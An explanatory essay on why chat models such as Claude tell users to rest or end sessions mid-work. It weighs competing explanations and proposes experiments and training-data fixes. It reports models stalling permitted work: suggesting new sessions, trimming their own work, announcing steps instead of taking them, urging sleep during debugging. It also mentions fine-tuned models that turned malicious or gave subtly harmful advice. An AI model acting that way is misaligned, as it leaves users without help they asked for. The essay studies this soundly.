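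Even a clear remark about length is weak evidence of why a model stopped, because some models wrote that the answer would be too long and then produced it correctly.

Asking Claude afterwards why it was in a hurry provides even weaker evidence. Its explanation is a new reply, based on the conversation so far and what it has learned about the reasons people give. Claude has no reliable view of the process that produced the earlier reply. If it says that the hour was late or the context window was nearly full, it makes sense to test that explanation by changing the hour or how full the window is and seeing whether the hurrying stops.

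### What newer models do

Anthropic has described context anxiety in later models several times but has never given a rate. The article on long-running agents reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", and its author dropped the context resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the slightly stronger claim that the behaviour "was gone" and the resets were no longer useful.

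A milder form of this behaviour returned in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. Suggesting a new session to someone who is still busy is a wrap-up move, so this warning is the closest thing to an official report of such moves in long conversations. The model does this most often when the surrounding software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or, if they can't, to add a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining."

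Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says the model sometimes ends its turn by announcing the next step instead of taking it, or by asking permission for work the user has already requested. The suggested instructions include "Do not stop because the context or session is long," so Anthropic evidently considered length a possible trigger. But it credits much of the instructions' effect to another sentence, which tells the model that the user isn't watching.

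In Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier*, a member of Cognition's team has since praised Claude Fable 5 for the opposite quality, saying the biggest thing they noticed was "how long it can be self-sufficient".

Agents also misjudge their budgets in the other direction. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether agents can tell that they will run out, and found that some realise it late and others remain optimistic throughout. Stopping at a prediction of failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but reduced successful runs by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up a 5-million-token budget before delivering their best work, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked the task complete early in the run. An agent with most of its budget left must have some other reason for finishing early.

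Context anxiety also explains the bedtime messages poorly. Users reported these messages from models between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which receive no token count through Anthropic's developer interface and now have million-token windows there. The user who was told they had "done enough for today" when just getting started cannot have filled much of any window. In the chat app, a full window need not end a conversation. According to Anthropic's help pages, the app summarises earlier messages to make room if the user has a paid plan and code execution switched on. This doesn't rule out an effect in the longest sessions, and the app may give the model information about length that the developer interface does not.

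### Answering too soon

Models have another problem in multi-turn conversations that is easy to confuse with wrapping up. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. One question was how long Jay needs to reach 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the target and the two rates over later turns.

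A small model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the 15 models tested averaged 90% when given the whole instruction at once and 65% when given it in pieces. The paper's headline figure is a 39% drop, presumably an average of the relative losses. Scores fell even in two-turn conversations.

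One reason was that models proposed full solutions before they had all the facts, and then relied too heavily on those early solutions. Given every fact except the melting, the answer to the snowball problem is three hours. Melting removes eight snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours. A model that has already answered three may try to adjust that answer instead of starting again.

"Three hours" is a premature answer, but it isn't a wrap-up move. The model treats the question as settled but leaves the conversation open, and it replies normally when the next piece of information arrives. Premature answers also come early in a conversation, so they don't explain why wrap-up moves would become more common later. Laban and Hayashi compared one turn with several while holding the information constant, and they measured the quality of the answers.

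The two mistakes could still be connected. After a model gives a solution it treats as final, the conversation looks finished, and a person might start to close at that point. Nobody has checked whether wrap-up moves cluster after premature answers.

### Style that shifts from turn to turn

If a model's behavior changes over a conversation, the way it ends conversations might change too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a model's persona through its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. It averages these over each response to place the response on a scale from the usual assistant to other characters. In three open models, conversations about therapy and philosophy often moved away from the assistant end or started further from it, while programming conversations generally stayed where they were. Many of the bedtime complaints came from programmers, so this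 drift is not a promising explanation for them, although none of the three models was Claude.

Drift can begin early, but it need not grow steadily. Ko and Geiping cite work from 2024 in which Llama 2 70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 sessions with care assistants for older adults, in which about one assistant turn in ten strayed from the assigned role. In sessions on physical wellness, the share rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to 38% between 60 and 70% of the way through. In most session types, drift peaked in the later middle, not at the end. In sessions about the person's past, the share never passed 6%, so the subject made at least as much difference as the stage of the conversation.

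*Model vs. User* (2026) tracks how strongly replies express values such as security and self-direction. In one open model, Qwen3-14B, this expression was strongest in the first turn and then faded towards a level that suited the user.

These results make it plausible that the rate of wrap-up moves could change over a conversation, but they don't show whether it would rise or fall. In each case, the number of tokens would normally have grown with the number of turns.

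| Source | What varied | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Nolan, on Cognition's workaround | Share of the window | Shortcuts and unfinished tasks, without counts |
| Igbinedion and colleagues | Length of the required answer, in one turn | Remarks about length, accuracy, tokens used |
| Laban and Hayashi | Turns over which the same information arrived | Quality of answers |
| *The Assistant Axis* | Turn number and subject | Position on a scale of personas |
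| *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* | Progress through the session and its type | Straying from the role |
| *Model vs. User* | Turn number and steering towards a value | Strength of the values expressed |

None of these researchers varied the apparent time of day or whether a topic had just ended, and none counted wrap-up moves. No one appears to have published how the rate of wrap-up moves changes with conversation length.

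### An experiment that would measure it

The experiment needs a request about work that is plainly unfinished, such as "The date parser still fails on 29 February. Can you find out why?" The researcher places it after 5, 20 or 80 turns of a programming conversation and collects the model's next reply. The last five turns are the same in every version, so the versions differ only in the older turns before them.

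To separate turns from tokens, the researcher puts a file of source code in the system prompt and adjusts its length. If each turn takes 400 tokens, the files would have these sizes:

| Total length | 5 turns | 20 turns | 80 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 30,000-token file | 24,000-token file | No file |
| 128,000 tokens | 126,000-token file | 120,000-token file | 96,000-token file |

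Differences along a row come from the number of turns, and differences down a column come from the number of tokens.

Extra versions of the 20-turn conversation each change one more thing. The system prompt can give the size of the context window as 160,000 tokens or as a million, so that the same 128,000 tokens seem to fill 80% or 13% of it. The user can mention that it is 9:10 in the morning or 11:40 at night, or give no time. Just before the request, the user can say that the previous fault is fixed or that it is still there. If only this last change raised the wrap-up rate, long sessions would contain more wrap-up moves because more topics end in them, not because of length itself.

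The earlier assistant replies must contain no wrap-up moves, because a model may repeat moves that already appear in the conversation. Writing those replies in advance keeps such moves out, but the model then continues a conversation it did not produce. A second run, in which the model writes its own replies, would show whether that matters.

Two raters who don't know which version a reply came from then decide whether it contains a wrap-up move. They must be accurate because wrap-up moves may be rare. If they made mistakes as often as the judge panel in *Lost in Context*, a doubling from 2% to 4% would appear as a rise from 22.4% to 23.6%.

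The number of replies depends on the size of the difference worth detecting. To compare two wrap-up rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each condition needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when the rates are equal. The 0.84 sets a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference when it is real. For rates of 2% and 4%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 replies per condition. The six conditions in the table would need 6,840. Distinguishing 2% from 3% would take about 3,820 replies per condition, while distinguishing 2% from 10% would take only about 135. Nobody has published a typical rate, so a small pilot should come first.

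The formula assumes that replies are independent, but replies to the same conversation are correlated. From a thousand replies to one conversation, a researcher learns mostly how the model handles that conversation. If the researcher collects ten replies to each conversation and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number of replies needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each condition then needs about 2,170 replies, from 217 different conversations.

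## Is imitation the cause, or does something else fit better?

Nobody has run an experiment that isolates the cause of wrap-up moves. For now, the explanations can only be judged on indirect evidence, such as how well they fit users' reports and whether the same mechanism produces similar habits elsewhere. Six are plausible or popular enough to examine. A seventh, context anxiety, fits the bedtime messages poorly. More than one explanation could be true. For example, a model could have learned the words "get some rest" from novels, write them often because of later training, and repeat them in a conversation because they already appear there.

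### A line that suits the character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, give the most developed version of the imitation idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). To predict the next line of a novel or a forum thread during pretraining, a model has to learn how people of many kinds talk and behave. The paper calls these learned characters personas. Given a transcript between a user and someone labelled "Assistant", a pretrained model continues with whatever that character would plausibly write. Later training adjusts the character, for example by making it better informed or more polite, but on their account it remains a character of the kind the model learned from text.

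On this view, a wrap-up move is a line of dialogue that the model writes for a character. Suppose a patient colleague has spent an evening hunting faults with someone, and the latest fault has just gone away. Many writers would have the colleague say, "Great work. Now get some sleep." A model that treats the Assistant as that sort of colleague would write the line too, unless the text made it very clear that the work was continuing.

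Some slips by assistants are hard to explain except as imitation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. "We'll pick back up in the morning" looks like the same kind of slip. Marks and colleagues also report that Claude models express joy after difficult debugging, and they know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly reward this.

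Those examples are anecdotes, but there is also experimental evidence that an assistant can pick up habits from fictional people. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the model Kimi K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people helping one another, none of which contained an AI. Half the stories had a friendly helper and half a dismissive one. In many of them, someone told the helper not to do something. Friendly helpers responded by talking about bees, and dismissive ones by talking about crows. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary chats on other subjects. When the user told it not to do something, it copied the friendly helpers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive helpers' habit about 10%. The researchers trained on stories with the animals swapped too, in case one animal was easier to learn than the other.

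In another of their experiments, a model picked up a habit that was rare in its training text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which only 100 showed a helper who began giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model did the same in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite.

The experiments show that a model can copy a habit from helpful people in stories and reproduce it at the matching moment in a chat, as the imitation hypothesis requires, but they don't show that this happened with closings. In the experiments, fine-tuning came at the end of training, and the habit was consistent within each type of character. In pretraining text, by contrast, scenes in which a friend says "go to bed" are scattered and mixed with others in which the friend keeps working.

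### Closings written over silence

Speech recognition is a clearer parallel, because most of the rival explanations don't apply there. OpenAI's Whisper turns recordings into text. One part processes the sound, and another, a language model, writes the words. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 recordings without speech, such as animal sounds, background noise and silence. It wrote words for 40.3% of them.

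| Invented text | Share of all invented outputs |
|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.76% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.32% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.58% |
| "bye" | 0.56% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.46% |
| "hello everyone welcome to my channel" | 0.02% |

Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases largely to training on video transcriptions. The phrase crediting a subtitling community makes that hard to doubt. The two versions of "thanks for watching" are several hundred times as common as the greeting, even though videos have beginnings too. One likely reason is that many videos end with music or silence around the speaker's last words, so a recording without speech resembles the end of a video more than the start.

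According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), Whisper relies on its language model when the audio provides little evidence, and outputs text that its training made likely. Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 room-noise clips and 97% of 600 music clips.

Learning from text that contains closings was enough to make Whisper write them where nothing was ending. Whisper has no caring character, no system prompt about the user's wellbeing and no motive to shorten a session. Gemini used the same phrase in front of the locked treasure box.

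But imitation easily explains wrap-up moves that follow silence. A question about a failing test gives a chat model strong evidence of what should come next. If the parallel holds closely, wrap-up moves should mostly follow messages such as "ok" or "nice", which leave the next line open. Some reports fit this less well. For example, the developer whom Claude asked about calling it a night still had three tasks open.

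The main problem with imitation is still that it doesn't explain why some models close conversations more often than others. The persona selection model doesn't help much here because it also fits the opposite habit. A companion app that begs its user to stay is playing a character familiar from fiction too, so the account can't predict which habit a given model will have. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, adds that longer and more intensive later training might make future assistants less like characters from text.

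### Training for a caring character

Differences between models are easier to explain if the cause lies in later training, where developers make different choices. In the same summary, Anthropic says it trains Claude to respond "warmly and empathetically". It bases rewards for replies in sensitive conversations partly on feedback from people.

Suppose a judge compares two correct answers to a programming question, and one ends with "It's been a long session, so get some rest." Many judges would prefer the kinder answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users found Claude's reminders "thoughtful". But because a judge reads the line only once, ratings of single replies could reward a sentence that is pleasant at first but irritating to a user who gets it three times in an evening.

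Training could produce bedtime messages even if the judges never saw any. Marks and colleagues argue that training on a narrow behaviour changes the model's whole idea of the character it is playing. One of their examples is a model that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people, as if it had learned that the Assistant was malicious. Similarly, rewarding concern for distressed users might lead the model to treat the Assistant as someone who worries about people in general, including those who only want help with code.

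If this explanation is right, the habit should be rare before preference training and more common afterwards. Models should also cite the user's welfare more often than other reasons for stopping. That matches the Claude reports. McAllister's phrase "character tic" is also compatible with this explanation, but it comes from an offhand post on X and shouldn't be read as a diagnosis.

Character training explains why Claude would bring up sleep better than it explains why a model would end a conversation, because a model can show concern and keep working. "You've been at this for hours, so here is the shortest fix" is as kind as "get some rest". Anthropic has not said that its judges preferred goodbyes in the middle of debugging, and Gemini's farewell to an imaginary audience showed no concern for anyone.

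### Instructions the user cannot see

Leo Derikiants, who runs the small AI research company Mind Simulation Lab, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that a system prompt might be influencing Claude. This is easier to check than most of the other explanations, because Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile app. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the two most relevant prompts.

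| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 with its system prompt. |
| March | The earliest bedtime messages that reporters have traced |
| Early April | A user complains that the advice turns up in every chat sooner or later. |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 with a revised prompt. |
| 13 May | Users are still posting new examples on Reddit. |
| Late May | A programmer reports that Claude tried to end a late-night session. |

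Under a new line in the April prompt, Claude should not ask a user to stay or "try to elicit another turn" if the user is ready to end the conversation. This line cannot have caused the complaints from March, and it addresses the opposite fault, trying to keep a user who wants to leave. A model might apply it too broadly and become more willing to let people go in general, but there is no evidence that complaints rose after 16 April.

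Another new instruction discourages wrapping up by having Claude see a task it has started through "to a complete answer rather than stopping partway". Users of Opus 4.7 still complained about bedtime messages. Either the instruction was too weak to stop the habit, or the model applied it only to finishing tasks and not to keeping conversations open.

Willison's list covers changes, so an instruction present in both prompts would not appear on it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language documentation page with a later prompt in English, has a long section on users' wellbeing. It covers self-harm, eating disorders and psychosis but does not mention sleep or rest. However, one passage calls for "care for the person's mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", which a model could apply to someone programming at two in the morning. The prompt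 also mentions a reminder that Anthropic may append to the user's message in long conversations to help Claude keep to its instructions. That reminder could also indicate to the model that the conversation has gone on for a long time. Both explanations are only possibilities, and the prompt dates from November 2026, months after the complaints.

That prompt also bears on whether Claude knows what time it is. Near the end, it has a placeholder named currentDateTime, which Anthropic's software replaces with a value before the model reads the prompt. The name suggests a date and an hour, but the published version doesn't show the value, so the model may not get both. The sentence around it explains how Claude should talk about events after its training ended, which requires only a date. The complaints also suggest that the models had only the date, since a model that had just read "8:30 a.m."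 would have little reason to promise to continue in the morning. But those models may have had the hour and ignored it.

The published prompts don't fully rule out system prompts as the cause. Anthropic does not publish the ones for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work, and many complaints came from programmers. Willison also points out that the published text omits the descriptions of Claude's tools. A developer could test for the effect of a system prompt by sending the same unfinished conversations to the model through Anthropic's developer interface without one. If the bedtime messages continued at the same rate, a hidden instruction would not be needed to explain them. Models also don't always follow a prompt, since Gemini left KichangKim's game after being told to stay.

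### One closing leads to another

A model takes the whole conversation as input for each reply, including its own earlier replies. If one of them contains "get some rest", the phrase becomes part of the pattern that the model continues. This could explain why a model told one user to go to sleep three times in one night.

People also adapt to the language around them, a process that linguists call convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared it in people and models. They took dialogues from an English-learning corpus, film scripts and radio interviews, and had 16 models take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn. They then compared each reply with the turn before it and with what the human speaker had originally said there. For features such as length, they used this score:

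similarity = 1 − |*a* − *b*| ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the values for the two turns. A 30-word reply to a 10-word message scores 0.5, and two turns of equal length score 1.

In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and corpus, the model reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than people did, and in 62.5% it matched that turn's length significantly better. Pretrained models generally matched the previous turn more closely than models further trained as assistants, though the assistants were more inclined to repeat names and other proper nouns.

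Blevins and colleagues also compared the first reply each model wrote with all the earlier turns. On most measures, the reply was more like the earlier turns of the speaker whose part the model had taken than like the other speaker's. An assistant that behaves this way in a chat would be especially likely to write replies that resemble its own previous ones.

None of these measures is about closings. A forum post, *Patterns of Conversational Inertia Across Models*, comes closer but is much weaker evidence. It rests mainly on one user's conversation with GPT-5.2, and a commenter complained that it was unclear what the author was testing. The model kept ending its replies with offers beginning "If you want". When the user objected, it agreed, explained the habit and did it again. The user counted 13 such phrases. The post also describes "premature conversational closure", in which a model attempts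 to conclude when there is nothing to complete.

Even a modest effect of this kind would matter a lot in long chats. Suppose a model writes a wrap-up move in 2% of its replies, rising to 20% once the conversation already contains one. In conversations with 40 replies, 45% of users would never see a wrap-up move, and the other 55% would see more than five each, on average. Across all conversations, the rate would climb from about 3% at the fifth reply to 12% at the fortieth, even though length itself had no effect. These numbers are invented, but they show how some users could find the habit unbearable while others never see it.

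Users may also reinforce the pattern unintentionally. Someone who replies "I'm not tired, it's the middle of the morning" adds more words about tiredness and mornings to the text the model continues.

Repetition can't explain the first wrap-up move in a conversation, so one of the other explanations must account for it. Clusters of wrap-up moves in real chats would not prove that repetition causes the later ones, because a user's mention of being up since five, for example, might prompt them all. A researcher can test whether repetition has an effect by taking a conversation that contains one wrap-up move, deleting only that sentence, and comparing the model's next replies to the two versions.

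### A tendency to leave

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested whether models leave conversations when they have a way to. The researchers were interested in AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should respect. Some people read the bedtime messages as a sign that Claude wants to get away, but the study can't confirm this because it observed only what models chose, and a model can choose to leave without wanting anything.

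Models could leave a conversation by calling a tool that ended it, by writing a fixed phrase, or by answering a question, briefly inserted by software, about whether they wanted to continue. Three open models then answered every user message in ShareGPT and a quarter of WildChat, and a conversation counted as an exit if the model left at any point.

Models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. These rates are probably too high. The models were continuing conversations that ChatGPT had started, and further tests suggested that another model's replies could raise the rate up to fourfold. About 22% of the departures under the inserted question were also false positives. After adjusting for both effects, Ensign and colleagues estimate real rates between 0.06% and 7%.

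They also wrote 1,630 prompts based on situations in which models had left, and tried them on many more models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open ones. If a tendency to leave caused the bedtime messages, one might expect Anthropic's models to stand out, but they don't. However, the study is from August 2025, before the Claude versions that users complained about came out.

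The situations also fit badly. Models left conversations when users were abusive, asked for something harmful or disgusting, or insisted on being the assistant themselves, but Claude told people to go to bed during ordinary, mostly friendly work. One overlap with programming is that the open model Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, apparently because it no longer treated its own answers as reliable. Long debugging sessions contain many failed fixes, so this explanation predicts wrap-up moves after failures, whereas imitation predicts them after successes, when people tend to close a topic.

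A wrap-up move is also a poor way to leave, because it keeps the chat open and usually includes a promise to resume. Since 2025, some Claude models have had a real exit, a tool that locks the chat, and its rules have little to do with tiredness. The July 2025 rules for Claude Opus 4, which Ensign and colleagues describe, made the tool a last resort and required Claude to give an explicit warning first. Claude was never to use it when someone might be at risk of suicide or violence. If a user asked Claude to end the chat, Claude first had to confirm that the user understood this was permanent.

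Anthropic later changed what it published about the tool. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the prompt for Claude Fable 5 allowed Claude to end a conversation after a single warning if a user mistreated it. Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, which does not mention the tool, Claude should stay steady and helpful with abusive users without becoming submissive. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model still described detailed rules, which it attributed to an unpublished part of its instructions. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one closely matches the rules from 2025.

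In October 2026 Anthropic also prohibited cruelty towards its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the ban applies only in "extreme cases where users repeatedly act cruelly toward our models". All these rules are about mistreatment or users who ask to end the chat, so none of them applies to a user who wants help with the next fault.

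### Saving computing power

The most cynical theory is that Anthropic wants people to log off because long conversations are expensive. The company does have a motive. Later replies generally cost more than early ones because the model has to process the whole conversation so far for each reply. Many users pay a fixed monthly price, so a very long session brings in no extra money.

Quiroz-Gutierrez calls the theory unlikely and gives two reasons, neither of which is conclusive. The first is that Claude has no information about how much someone uses it. That means it can't single out heavy users, but any model can detect that the current conversation is long, and a company could train it to end long conversations. The second is that Anthropic had just agreed to take more than 300 gigawatts of computing capacity from SpaceXAI. The figure must be a mistake, probably for megawatts, since the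 total capacity of all US power stations is roughly 1,300 gigawatts. A deal made shortly before mid-May is also weak evidence of whether capacity was short in March, when the complaints began.

There are better reasons to doubt that the bedtime messages are meant to save computing power. A bedtime message doesn't end the session, and a user who argues with it sends another message that the model has to process. Anthropic can limit usage directly, which is certain to save computing power. The message also appeared to people who had only just started, when there was almost nothing to save. And McAllister said publicly that the company hoped to remove the habit.

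If cost were the reason, wrap-up moves should be more common when computers are busy and rarer among developers who pay for every token, since the company earns more from their longer conversations. Nobody has published figures on either pattern. The only evidence for this theory is that companies have a motive, so it is the weakest of the six.

### Wording and frequency

Imitation explains the wording of wrap-up moves well but explains the differences between models poorly. Later training explains those differences better than it explains the wording. Models may learn from pretraining how to word these moves and where they belong in a conversation, while later training determines how often they make them. This is an inference from other model habits, and no one has tested it on closings.

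The mathematics of preference training shows how such a division could work. In the standard idealised version, the developer rewards preferred replies but also penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. For replies with and without a wrap-up move, the result is

odds after training = odds before training × *e*^(Δ*r* ÷ β)

where Δ*r* is the average advantage in reward for replies that contain one, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose 0.5% of replies contained a wrap-up move before this stage. If judges like the moves enough for Δ*r* ÷ β to equal 2, the rate rises to 3.6%. If they dislike them equally, it falls to 0.07%. Two developers who started from the same pretrained model would end up with rates about fifty times apart, and their models would still use similar words. A phrase that the model almost never wrote beforehand stays rare unless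 the reward for it is very large. Real training follows this formula only roughly, and supervised fine-tuning can introduce new phrases directly.

Some evidence from other traits supports the same view. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined two families of open models for activity patterns that correspond to traits such as flattery and malice. These patterns formed early in pretraining. Researchers could still use them to strengthen or weaken the same traits in the finished assistants, although each stage of later training had changed how the traits were expressed. None of the four personas the paper covers is defined by how it ends a conversation.

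Zolkepli, for example, tested the speech recogniser Whisper and a Malay version that other developers had fine-tuned with recordings containing no speech. The original wrote words for 59.5% of the clips of room noise, and the fine-tuned version for 16.7%. These errors came from the original training data, but further training reduced them by more than two thirds. It also made the recogniser miss some words that people had spoken. The two versions of Llama 3 8B that differed so much in recognising endings also shared their pretraining.

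### Predictions that would tell the explanations apart

The table gives the simplest form of each explanation. A *base model* has had only pretraining. A researcher can make it act as an assistant by showing it a few example dialogues and letting it write the next reply.

| Explanation | Base model acting as an assistant | Finished assistant without a system prompt | Different developers | Most likely moment |
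|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | Wrap-up moves common | No change | Similar rates | After a solved problem or a mention of the night |
| Training for a caring character | Rare | No change | Rates depend on the character | When the user seems tired or stressed |
| Hidden instructions | Rare | Large fall | Rates depend on the prompt | Wherever the instruction applies |
| Repetition | Strong once one move is present | No change | Similar clustering | After an earlier wrap-up move |
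| Tendency to leave | No clear prediction | No change | Rates vary | After abuse or a failed fix |
| Saving computing power | None | A fall only if the prompt carries the instruction | Higher where capacity is short | In long, costly sessions |
| Imitation for wording, later training for frequency | Present, in familiar words | No change | Similar words, different rates | After a solved problem or a mention of the night |

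The easiest comparison is between an assistant with and without its system prompt, which any developer can run. The most informative is between a base model and the assistant made from it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) treats this second comparison as a general way to test the persona selection model, by checking how much of an assistant's behaviour researchers can understand from its base model. In a test of closings, the example dialogues must contain no goodbyes, because base models copy their context even more readily than assistants do. Outsiders can't run this test on Claude or Gemini, whose base models are not public. They would have to use open models, which may not have the habit of ending conversations to the same degree.

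Recent base models add a further complication because the web text they are trained on includes many conversations with chatbots. Marks and colleagues expect that, without special training, a new assistant's emotional language would often mimic that of earlier assistants. A base model from 2026 that writes "get some rest" could have learned it from a novel or from an older Claude. A base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would largely avoid that ambiguity.

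## Would changing the training dialogues help?

If a model learns wrap-up moves from the dialogues in its training data, a developer should be able to reduce them by changing those dialogues. No one appears to have published a test of this on closings. Researchers have tried similar methods on other habits, from stock phrases to harmful advice, and the results range from complete success to no effect.

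### Four changes to the data

The simplest change is to remove closings that the assistant makes without any cue from the user. Deleting only the closing sentence keeps the rest of the dialogue, while dropping every dialogue that contains one would lose a lot of good help.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text filtered for medical content, using either a coarse method that removed whole medical documents or a fine one that replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder. With the fine method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for the coarse method. The fine method also did less damage to the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology.

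Deleting a closing from a dialogue can leave the user's next message without context. For example, "I'm not tired, keep going" makes no sense if the sentence it answered is gone. A developer can avoid this by *masking* the closing, which means leaving it in the text but excluding it from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The model still processes the closing as context but isn't trained to write it.

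In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested masking on names by fine-tuning a small open model on facts about invented authors. The model used an author's name in 34.3% of its answers after ordinary training and in 4.1% after training with the names masked. Fully correct answers also fell, from 28.2% to 20.8%.

A developer could also give long dialogues more weight, so that the model sees fewer endings overall. This works less well than it sounds. Suppose that a fifth of the dialogues still running end at each turn, and that each dialogue now counts in proportion to its length. A dialogue that ends at turn *n* counts *n* times, while those that reach turn *n* have an average length of *n* + 4. The ending rate in the reweighted data is therefore

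*h*(*n*) = 0.2*n* ÷ (*n* + 4)

This gives 4% at turn 1, 11% at turn 5 and 17% at turn 20. The rate is lower than before at every turn, but it now rises as the conversation goes on. Reweighting mostly removes early endings and has the least effect in long sessions, where many of the complaints about Claude came from. It may still help if long dialogues contain more examples of users carrying on after a lull, but no published experiment seems to have tested reweighting on closings.

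Adding such examples directly is more promising. In these dialogues the user would say "OK, that works", the assistant would add nothing further, and the user would bring up the next fault. Training dialogues that mostly stop at "OK, that works" give a model little evidence that more may follow.

In speech software, *end-of-turn detectors* judge whether a speaker has finished or is only pausing. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (2026) describes one detector trained twice, on conversations and on single complete utterances. On the most spontaneous test recordings, the false-alarm rate was 6.6% after training on conversations and 44.7% after training on single utterances. Both versions detected the real endings, but the version trained on single utterances, which contained few mid-turn pauses, also classified hesitations as endings. These rates don't apply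 to chat models, because a pause within a turn is much shorter than a lull between two programming tasks, but the mistake is similar.

Long dialogues are expensive to write by hand, and models are unreliable at writing them, as Gong and colleagues found with their counselling dialogues. Generated dialogues may also stop too early. *SPASM* (2026) has a model decide when a dialogue should end, and one condition is that the user's last message contains no question. "OK, thanks" contains no question, so a detector like this might end the dialogue just before the part that would be useful for training. A developer could avoid this by having the simulated user raise something new after the thanks in a fixed share of dialogues.

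### The masked loss on one dialogue

With masking, the loss for a dialogue is

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier text)

Here *x*ₜ is a token in one of the assistant's replies, and *p* is the probability the model gave it. The lower *p* is, the larger −log *p* is. The switch *m*ₜ is 0 for tokens in an assistant's unprompted closing and 1 for all other tokens.

In an invented six-turn dialogue, a user reports that a date parser fails on 29 February. The assistant explains the fix and adds, "Great progress tonight. Get some sleep!" The user asks about time zones instead, and the assistant answers. The user then writes, "That works. Good night!" and the assistant wishes the user good night too. The assistant's words contribute the following amounts, which are also invented.

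| Assistant's words | Tokens | Average −log *p* | *m*ₜ | Contribution to *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fix for the parser (turn 2) | 60 | 0.5 | 1 | 30 |
| "Great progress tonight. Get some sleep!" (turn 2) | 8 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 instead of 12 |
| The answer about time zones (turn 4) | 50 | 0.4 | 1 | 20 |
| "Good night!" (turn 6) | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |

The loss is 53 instead of 65, and training no longer pushes the model towards the sentence about sleep.

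The last "Good night!" keeps *m*ₜ = 1 because it completes an adjacency pair that the user began. If a developer masked every such reply, the model would have no examples of answering a goodbye, and might respond to one with another paragraph about time zones. Several models that Moore and colleagues tested already tend to keep explaining after "got it". The mask therefore has to depend on what the user has just said, because a list of farewell words would mask turn 6 as well as turn 2.

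Masking and deletion also teach the model different things about what follows a fix. If the developer deletes the closing, the end-of-turn token comes straight after the fix, and the model learns to stop there. With masking, the next token is "Great", which doesn't count towards the loss, so the dialogue teaches nothing about what should follow the fix. Even so, masking may weaken a habit from pretraining. In the names experiment, the model used the names in 57.5% of its answers before any fine-tuning, mostly by copying them from the question, and masking brought the rate far below that without penalising a single name.

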